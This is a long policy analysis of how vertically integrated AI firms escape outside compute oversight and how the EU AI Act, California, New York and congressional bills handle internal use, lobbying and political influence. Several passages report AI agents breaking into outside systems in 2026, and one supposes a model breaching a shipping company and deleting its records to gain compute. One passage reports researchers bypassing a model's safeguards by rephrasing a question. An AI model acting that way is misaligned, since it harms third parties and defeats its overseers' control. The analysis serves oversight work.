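The 2024 proposal came close to this line because it required providers to report models based on their capabilities without saying how to assess those capabilities. Lu's distinction would allow a rule based on chip numbers and training time, which are also what a provider can measure best. Such a rule would leave out most of what a regulator wants to know about a model's safety.

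An integrated firm holds both its data and the keys to it, so nobody would have to force an outside provider to unlock a customer's files. Google could still object to a government search of its records, but no third company would be involved.

### The same training run under four arrangements

Suppose a law requires labs to notify the government before using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and requires whoever runs the machines to report any lab that doesn't. A lab secretly starts a run of this size on 29,000 H100s and says the chips are answering customers' requests.

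| | Outside cloud | Cloud of an investor and rival | Site run by a partner for the lab | The lab's own site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows that the lab has enough chips? | The cloud company | The cloud company | The partner | The lab |
| Who could notice the training? | The cloud company | The cloud company | The partner, if it can see network traffic or chip use | The lab's own data centre staff |
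| What might keep them silent? | Fear of losing a customer | The same fear, and a stake in the lab | Fear of losing the site's only tenant | Loyalty, or fear for their jobs |
| Who could stop the run? | The cloud company | The cloud company | The partner, within the terms of the lease | The lab's management |

An outside cloud company would know from the order that the lab could pass the threshold in about 100 days. Once the run started, the network traffic would look like training, which would not fit the lab's explanation. The cloud company could ask the lab for evidence, as a bank may question a payment, and report the lab if the answer was unconvincing. It would risk losing a valuable customer, but it would earn the same rent whether the new model succeeded or failed.

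Amazon can monitor Anthropic in the same ways, but its interests are different. Its stake in Anthropic would probably gain value from a successful model, which gives it a reason to accept a weak explanation. Amazon is also developing a frontier model, so it could gain from delaying Claude. Anthropic might then suspect that a report from Amazon was meant to hurt a competitor, and it would not want Amazon to see how it trains its models. Fist raises this problem with the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to collect information about models that compete with their own.

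Heim and colleagues think that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". But people at both companies would have to keep a false report secret, and an investigator could compare Amazon's bills with Anthropic's records.

If Google started the run on its own machines, its data centre staff could make the same measurements, but they would report them to managers at the same company that was training the model. A legal duty to report would still apply, but Google would be reporting on itself. The government would learn of a hidden run only if an employee came forward or an inspector found it.

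Anthropic Direct, the company's plan for dedicated data centres, falls between these arrangements. Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing agreements for it around 30 September 2026. Its partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. A partner that runs the building would know how much electricity the machines used, but not what they were doing. It may have little reason to measure individual jobs, because Anthropic pays a fixed rent for the equipment and no other customers share it.

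Anthropic Direct could reduce what Amazon, Google and Microsoft learn about Anthropic's business, and what a regulator could learn from them. A partner that does not make AI models would have no competitive motive to misuse this information, so it might be a more trustworthy source for regulators than Amazon if the law required it to keep proper records.

Several outside companies still run OpenAI's machines, though each may see only part of its work. OpenAI's planned chip would not by itself end this outside visibility, though a provider might have to retrain its monitoring software to recognise training on the new hardware. OpenAI would lose the outside visibility only if it also ran the data centres itself, which would put it in much the same position as Google.

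### How much checking took place?

A lab that stops renting from an outside cloud escapes a check that has mostly been hypothetical. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that American cloud companies had no obligation to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 export rule requires cloud companies to report an American lab's training run in the United States. Providers also promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep the machines working or to obey the law.

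Cloud companies sometimes act against a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft began investigating only because of that report, and said that it had examined its own business records and had not read the customer's files. The case did not involve training a frontier model, but it shows that a provider can investigate and punish a powerful customer using business records alone.

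Microsoft had a more direct role at OpenAI, through a joint Deployment Safety Board set up to review new models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model in those tests, then confirmed that it had.

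In this case, the cloud company itself went ahead without the review. Microsoft wanted a better search engine, so it had its own reason to release GPT-4 early. One episode doesn't show how the board usually worked, but it supports the worry about partners that both profit from a model. An outside cloud provider with no product to launch would have had less reason to hurry, though it probably wouldn't have had a seat on such a board either.

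The break-ins by AI models in 2026 also suggest limits to what an outside cloud company could catch. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during training and testing that OpenAI had authorised, so a cloud company watching chip use and traffic between machines might have seen nothing unusual until the agents reached outside systems. Recognising the danger earlier required reading what the agents were doing, which cloud companies normally do not do.

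### Evaluators, audits and duties on site operators

Evaluators who work inside a lab could see much more. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI said it would do the same. With enough access, an evaluator could read training plans, test unfinished models and ask researchers why a run had changed. This arrangement would work equally well at Google, because it does not depend on who owns the data centre.

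But an evaluator cannot switch off the machines, and a lab that invites evaluators can limit what they see or ask them to leave. Their independence would depend on who pays them, whether they can choose which records to inspect, and whether they may report to a government without the lab's permission. A cloud company learns about its tenant's compute use without asking. The best arrangement for a lab that rents compute would probably use both evaluators and the cloud company, so that evaluators could compare the lab's account of a training run with the company's bill.

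Auditors face a similar difficulty at an integrated firm. Larsen and Dean propose audited reports on how companies divide their compute, which would depend on accurate records. An auditor of Anthropic can ask Amazon or Google for a second set of records, but Google's records of chips and jobs all come from Google itself, so the main outside evidence would be electricity use and chip deliveries. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks. A firm that did not know which week's records an inspector would request would have to falsify all of them to be safe.

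Governments could also place duties on whoever operates a large computing site, whether or not it has outside customers. The 2023 order included a simple version of this, requiring companies to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, if its internal network was fast enough. The requirement applied to Google as much as to a cloud company, but it revealed only that the machines existed and where they were. It ended with the rest of the order in 2025.

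Where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, Heim and colleagues also propose more outside scrutiny, a scheme to protect and encourage whistleblowers, and perhaps licences for compute providers, which a government could withdraw if a provider made false reports. Whistleblowers matter most at an integrated firm because its employees may be the only people who can see a hidden run.

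They also want rules that keep compute providers independent enough of their customers. At Google, such a rule could require the data centre division to keep records that model developers cannot alter, and to show those records to inspectors without asking the developers first. Both groups would still answer to Sundar Pichai, so this would be a weaker check than having a separate company run the machines. Complete separation would give Google's developers an outside compute provider, but it would mean breaking up the integrated firm.

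## Who owes which legal duty when one firm does everything?

Most AI laws assign duties by role. The company that trains a model, the one that builds it into a product, and the one that uses the product at work each owe different duties to regulators or to the next company in the chain. An integrated firm can hold all three roles. Google, for example, trains Gemini, builds it into Search and Workspace, and uses it in its own business.

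### Roles under the EU's AI Act

Suppose a lab trains a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks. A software company uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants, and a bank uses the program to hire staff. Under the European Union's AI Act, the lab is the model provider, the software company is the system provider and the bank is the deployer.

The lab must keep technical documentation on the model and give the software company the information it needs to use the model properly. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of compute. If a model poses such a risk, the lab must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European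 Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so the software company has to manage the program's risks, write instructions for it and show that it meets the Act's standards. The bank has to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the program. The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

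### What happens when the roles merge

If Google did all three jobs, it would owe all three sets of duties. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, under which a company that builds its own model into its own system has to meet the duties for both models and systems.

A merged firm loses the scrutiny that separate companies give each other. A bank that would have to answer for misusing a program has a reason to demand clear instructions from the software company that sells it. The software company can refuse to buy a model from a lab that won't explain how the model was tested. Google's recruiters could ask Google DeepMind the same questions, but they could hardly sue it or choose another supplier without their management's approval.

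Outside customers don't always get good answers either. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) warn that companies may be held responsible for failures in models they have little control over. They describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 of its accounts. Belo's only recourse was an online form. A customer of that size can't demand much from Anthropic, so merging the roles probably removes more scrutiny when the customer would otherwise have been a company like Microsoft.

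An integrated firm, however, can't shift the blame to another company. If the program unfairly rejected older applicants and the companies were separate, the bank might blame the software company, which might blame the lab. Davis and colleagues note that it is unclear how far a company can modify someone else's model before it takes on a provider's legal duties. An integrated firm is responsible either way. It could put each role in a different subsidiary, since the Act places duties on legal persons, but regulators would find the same management running all of them.

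Even when responsibility is clear, there is no guarantee that anyone checks how the parts work together. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite inadequate review of a control software update and poor pilot training as main causes. Aviation rules require independent auditors to test such parts together as a whole system. AI has no comparable requirement. Davis and colleagues cite a survey which found that only 3% of measures for responsible AI examined a full system, while about 57% examined the model. This gap matters more at an integrated firm because no downstream customer will test the combination before using it.

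### The state frontier laws

American states regulate frontier models mainly through the company that trains them. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a rich group can't avoid these duties by putting its lab in a subsidiary that earns little.

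New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly identical provisions on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws in detail. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of developers | Not required | Required of large developers, with renewal every two years |
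| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage critical risks, and an anonymous channel | No equivalent provision |

In both states, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and it must publish a transparency report before doing so. Internal use doesn't trigger that report, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively",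 so a developer has to decide for itself when its internal use requires a review.

### One incident under five sets of rules

Suppose an integrated American firm has trained a frontier model and uses it to manage software in its own data centres. It has never offered the model to anyone else. To get more computing power for a job, the model breaks into a shipping company's servers and deletes the company's booking records to make room. The company loses $40 million, but nobody is hurt.

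The table applies the EU and state laws, along with two bills before the US Congress in late 2026.

| Law or bill | Would it cover this incident? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the firm's staff in the EU use the model | The firm may use it only in the United States |
| California, SB 53 | The firm has general duties, but may not have to report the incident | The damage may be too small |
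| New York, RAISE Act | Probably the same as California, from January 2027 | The model may have no link to New York |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Apparently not | The firm never offered the model to third parties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably | An emergency order would need an imminent catastrophic risk |

None of these rules would by itself compensate the shipping company, which would have to sue the firm under ordinary liability law.

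#### The EU

The AI Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a firm doesn't need a customer to fall under the Act. If engineers in Dublin used the model to manage the data centres, the firm would arguably have put a system into service. Under Recital 97, it would then also have placed the model on the market.

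The Act has a narrow exemption for models used only in internal processes. The process must not be essential to a product or service that the firm provides to others, and the use must not affect people's rights. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists internal processes that fail either test among the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. Using a model to run data centres that serve customers would probably fail the first test. According to the Commission, the exemption is also unavailable for any model with systemic risk, which would include nearly every frontier model.

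Pistillo also considers two exemptions in the Act. The first covers research and testing before a company puts a system into service, but this model was already in use. The second covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, though the meaning of "scientific" is unclear. Pistillo looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model built to study deception in a laboratory would be exempt, while one that helps a company use its chips more efficiently would not. Pistillo acknowledges that size is a questionable test, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. But the model in this example was doing commercial work, so its purpose was not solely scientific.

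If only the firm's American staff used the model, its best defence is probably that it put nothing into service in the EU. But the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so sending the model's research results to the Dublin office might be enough to bring the firm under the Act. It is much less clear that a break-in at a German shipping company would count as "using" the model's output in the EU.

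Even if the Act applies, regulators may learn little before something goes wrong. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply, requires signatories to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal system, regulators would mostly receive a general description of the firm's safety procedures, because the detailed report on a model is due when the firm places it on the market. This seems to conflict with Recital 97, because if building the model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

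#### California and New York

California's law covers the firm, but the $40 million break-in may not count as a critical safety incident. Property damage normally counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A loss of control that injures a single person also counts, but nobody was hurt here. The break-in would therefore qualify only if the model had deceived the firm to escape its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

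The firm would still have to submit its quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. A careful firm would presumably mention the break-in, but the law requires only a summary, not the test results or incident logs behind it.

New York's shorter deadline would help only if the firm had to report the incident. The RAISE Act also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A firm that kept both its engineers and its machines in other states could argue that the Act didn't cover the model.

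### Why internal use is hard to regulate

Developers' most capable models are often not yet available to outsiders. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Internal models can also be riskier, because developers sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training runs.

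Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how regulators deal with this. The first is uncertainty over when internal use counts as deployment. The second is timing, because a company can keep changing an internal model without ever releasing a new version. Retraining the model daily would produce about 90 versions between quarterly summaries. California and New York let developers set their own criteria for which changes require a new disclosure, and a developer could truthfully call each day's change minor even if the model became much more capable over the quarter.

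The third gap is that AI regulators mostly depend on what the developer tells them. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, put inspectors on site, and drug regulators see the plan for a clinical trial before it starts. Customers, journalists and researchers quickly discover what a public AI model can do, but they can't test one that stays inside the company.

Kwon and Casper find a circular version of this problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025. The bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining. The bill's main penalty would apply only when the model left the developer's custody. New York's registration rule partly solves this problem because it lets officials know which companies to ask, though not which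 models those companies have.

These gaps also exist at independent labs, which use their own models heavily. Integration widens them because work that would otherwise involve a customer becomes internal use. If Anthropic sold a social network a model for choosing which posts people see, it would be making the model available to a third party and would owe California a transparency report. If the same company owned the lab and the network, it might never owe that report. Elon Musk, whose company owns both Grok and the social network X, has written that Grok will read every post and watch every video there, more than 100 million a day.

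Similarly, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, has improved the efficiency of Google's data centres, chip design and AI training. An independent lab would have had to sell such an agent to a cloud company and a chip designer for it to do the same work. Google and SpaceX also offer versions of Gemini and Grok to the public, so they can't avoid transparency reports altogether. The gap in disclosure is widest where the internal version is newer than the public one or has fewer safeguards.

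The EU deals with this better than the American states. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's rules for models can apply to internal processes that are essential to a service or affect people's rights. Choosing posts for millions of users seems to meet both conditions.

### Two bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, shows how easily a law can miss internal use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of $20 million a day, about 11% of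 Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "structured testing". The Hugging Face attack, which came just before the bill, began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. The shipping company's case falls outside structured testing, but the firm had never offered the model to anyone, so the bill apparently would not apply there either.

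The bill's financial tests could also treat integrated firms differently. To be covered, a system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anthropic's revenue from Claude is easy to identify, but Meta offers its assistant free in WhatsApp and earns most of its money from advertising, so it could dispute how much of its revenue came from the model. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so it might fall outside the bill for months unless officials treated it as a version of an older system.

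Lawmakers could fix most of this by dropping the third-party condition and relying on the cost of training. They could also exempt tests only while the effects stay inside the test environment, so the exemption would end when a model attacked an outside company.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closer to covering internal use. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In the shipping case, the Secretary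 would have to show that the model still posed a danger far greater than a $40 million loss.

Neither bill was law at the start of December 2026. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

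The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had not yet settled how it would affect state laws. The original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found no bill text that matched it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

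### Regulating the company instead of the model

Regulating the company that builds AI models is one way to avoid arguing over which models count. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Banking regulation works similarly. A bank needs a licence, adequate capital and regular inspections whatever loans it makes, and its regulator doesn't have to approve each loan.

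A company-wide rule would handle the shipping case well. The firm would have to control and report on everything its models did, so it wouldn't matter whether it had released this one. Daily retraining would matter less too, because the duty to run a safe operation wouldn't depend on identifying a new version. Regulators would also know whom to inspect, because companies that spend billions on AI research are much easier to find than unreleased models.

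The rule could also cover a firm's data centres, whereas a law that covers only models might give inspectors no right to see the machine records.

This approach could miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model, because the company might fall below the size threshold. A threshold based on AI spending would also be harder to apply to Google, which spreads AI work across many divisions, than to Anthropic, which does little else. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to regulate Google DeepMind or the whole of Alphabet. Alphabet could move risky work to another division if the rules covered only the lab, but covering the whole group might require AI inspectors to oversee products such as maps and phones. A sensible compromise would cover any part of the group that trains or runs frontier models, or controls the hardware they run on.

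California's law and the FRONTIER Act already combine the two approaches, since a company's size determines its duties only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. Kwon and Casper suggest other changes that would fit either approach, including regular access for inspectors, reports that contain the underlying test data, and fines that rise with a company's revenue. They also raise the possibility of barring a firm from releasing products until its internal use complies with the law. Such a ban might deter Google more than a fine would, but it would work only if someone discovered the violation.

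### Separating infrastructure from models

A more drastic remedy would forbid one company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed this on 1 October 2026 in her National AI Charter Act, a framework for legislation that is not yet a bill. Under her plan, every AI company would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that chartered companies also could not run search engines or social networks.

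Google would therefore have to separate Gemini from its data centres and its search engine. Amazon would have to choose between its cloud business and its own models. Jayapal would also ban cross-ownership of shares, so Google and Amazon would presumably have to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2025) also recommends structural separation. He is mainly concerned about competition and national security, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two thirds of the cloud market, but he also wants know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. The combination is important for AI oversight because separation would restore the outside provider that an integrated firm lacks, but that provider would still need a legal duty to report what it noticed.

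Separation would also turn some internal use into external deployment. In the shipping case, the lab would no longer own the data centres, so it would have to offer its model to the company that did. California would then require a transparency report, and this would meet the Kill Switch Act's third-party condition. But the lab's use of its models to write code and design their successors, which may be the most dangerous internal use, would remain internal.

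Separation would have drawbacks for safety. It would rule out a single security team for the whole system, and a large group's other businesses would no longer help to pay for harm. Any of the leading labs could afford the shipping company's $40 million, but a much larger accident might leave victims with a claim against a company that had lost most of its value. Lawmakers could require insurance to make up for this, though insurers might not cover the largest losses.

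The rule would be hardest to apply to a lab that leases its data centres, as Anthropic plans to do with its dedicated sites. If the law forbids only legal ownership, Anthropic could keep nearly all of an owner's control. Google could then sell its data centres to an investment fund, lease them back and run them much as before. If the law forbids control, Anthropic might have to give up its dedicated sites and return to sharing clouds with other customers, even though it owns very little. Anthropic's option to pay Broadcom partly in notes that can become shares might also break the ban on cross-ownership. Broadband Breakfast notes that Jayapal's framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures.

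A better test would be based on who operates the machines, who keeps the records and who can switch the power off. A leased site would pass if an outside company did all three and had a legal duty to report to the government. Google could pass by hiring an independent operator for the data centres that train Gemini, which would restore much of the outside check without breaking up the company. Google's wealth would still be available to compensate victims, but it would have to share responsibility for security with the operator.

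## Do integrated firms have more power over their regulators?

AI companies try to weaken or stop laws that would restrict them, and integrated firms may be better at this than independent labs. A company has power over a regulator if it can get the regulator to make a decision it would not otherwise have made. Access, such as a meeting with the regulator, is easier to observe than power but may achieve nothing.

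### Where bargaining power comes from

A company can influence its regulators by paying for lobbyists and election campaigns, promising investment and jobs, supplying services that a government needs, offering expertise that officials lack, or threatening to withhold its products. Integration strengthens some of these methods much more than others.

| Source of power | Does integration increase it? | Main limit |
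|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and campaign money | Hardly; any rich company can spend it | Opponents spend too, and voters may object |
| Investment and jobs | Yes, if the firm chooses where to build | A finished data centre can't move |
| Services the government uses | Yes, if one firm supplies both the cloud and the model | Agencies can use several suppliers |
| Expertise | Partly; a cloud owner also learns about other companies | Rivals and outside experts can contradict it |
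| Withholding products | Yes, if people rely on many of the firm's products | The firm loses sales and may provoke retaliation |

A company that hasn't yet chosen a site can ask several governments for tax breaks or faster permits. Marciniak points out that a few very large electricity customers can affect how a region plans its grid while keeping the option of building elsewhere. They lose that option once they have built. Ohio, for instance, has introduced special tariffs that make data centres bear more of the risk of new power infrastructure. Independent labs have some of the same leverage because their long contracts help determine which sites get built.

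An agency that has adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products will find it expensive to switch suppliers, and even more expensive if it gets its cloud, office software and AI model from that same company.

Integration can also affect the experts a regulator would consult. Researchers without large amounts of compute may be unable to check a company's claims about a frontier model. Cloud companies often give universities free or cheap computing, but Marciniak warns that this can steer research towards topics that suit the provider. A lab that rents the machines it uses has less computing to give.

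### Lobbying in Washington

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, except Amazon's, which is Bloomberg's, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and Fortune (2026). A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

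| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 | – | – |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | – | 3.0 | – |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | – | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Anthropic probably spent no more than about $4 million on lobbying in 2025, since UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that the company spent only slightly more than $1 million in its biggest quarter that year. The sources also count differently. Issue One includes Alphabet's subsidiaries, for example, while Axios gives $2.9 million for Google alone in the first quarter of 2026.

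Meta spent about $19 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as Anthropic. Only part of that money concerns frontier AI, because Meta's lobbyists also work on matters such as children's online safety (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026). Meta has employed federal lobbyists since 2009, whereas OpenAI hired its first in November 2023 and Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024.

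The labs could easily afford to catch up on lobbying. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would cover Meta's 2025 lobbying budget in less than four hours. Nvidia, which dominates one layer and owns few of the others, raised its lobbying spending nearly eightfold between 2024 and 2025. The differences in lobbying therefore seem to come more from companies' age, range of business and political strategy than from integration.

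Older companies have far more lobbyists in Washington than newer ones. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists and Meta for 86. A large team can follow many bills at once and may notice an awkward clause in time to object to it. This gives the older companies an advantage in access, but the head count alone doesn't show how often their objections succeed.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

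Two networks of political groups funded largely by the AI industry opposed each other in the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation. Its donors gave $125 million and included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The other network, Public First, wanted stricter rules. Its main group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's $40 million was about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, so lobbying figures alone greatly understate the lab's political spending.

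NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

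The most expensive fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written New York's RAISE Act, which Leading the Future opposed. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost, but the act remained in place. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law.

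Helping a candidate win office doesn't guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

Integrated firms also took part in the elections. Meta launched two political committees in 2025, one of which pledged "tens of millions" for state candidates friendly to AI, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, spent more than $445 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that about $224 million of that went to Texas, where Republicans lost nearly every statewide race. The money was Musk's own, so he could have spent it even if SpaceX had rented all its data centres.

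### The government's disputes with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government twice acted against an independent lab, a rough test of how exposed such a lab is. In the first dispute, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions, and the Pentagon blacklisted it in March. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had an interest in making the change look easy, but the claim suggests that a government can replace a model in months. Replacing a cloud that holds an agency's records would probably take longer.

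In the second dispute, the Commerce Department issued an order in June barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. Media reports traced the order to Amazon. Its researchers had reportedly gotten information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question, and the company took the finding to the White House. Some reports said Amazon had told Anthropic first.

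Amazon may simply have been worried by its finding. It had a lot to lose by harming Anthropic, which Roytburg credits with more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. But Amazon also sells competing models, and two analysts told her that it had reasons to welcome a setback for the leading lab. If the reports are right, an integrated supplier's expertise and access helped it trigger government action against its own customer. But the reports don't establish that officials would have ignored the same finding from a small security company.

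Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reveal the same information without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal in any model built to write secure code. OpenAI is about as dependent on rented machines as Anthropic, yet the government did not bar its model. Anthropic's poor relations with the administration therefore explain its treatment better than its lack of data centres does.

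Integration would have affected the consequences more. An order against Anthropic's best models threatens the whole company, whereas Google could fall back on its other businesses and argue for longer. But Google also has more business that an angry government could retaliate against, and it accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI accepted similar terms, so we can't tell from Google's choice which effect is stronger. No integrated firm refused, so nobody knows how the Pentagon would have responded if one had.

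The two disputes did not cripple Anthropic, which kept growing and went ahead with its record share offering.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

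The one-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to monitor those models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and assign an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and requires no particular testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide what the auditor examines. The board committee may also be less independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has the votes to replace any director who serves on it, whereas a separate trust chooses most of Anthropic's board.

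All six companies accepted the same text, so integrated firms didn't get easier terms than independent labs. The industry as a whole gained an agreement without penalties, soon after a series of break-ins by AI models. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the agreement as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The agreement leaves room for later laws and could make them easier to write if companies first show that outside audits are practical. It could also give opponents of regulation a reason to say that no law is necessary.

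None of the four layers applies to a company that only supplies computing power. Amazon and Microsoft run many of the machines that Anthropic and OpenAI use, and the accord imposes no requirements on them in that role.

### Antitrust cases and hostile voters

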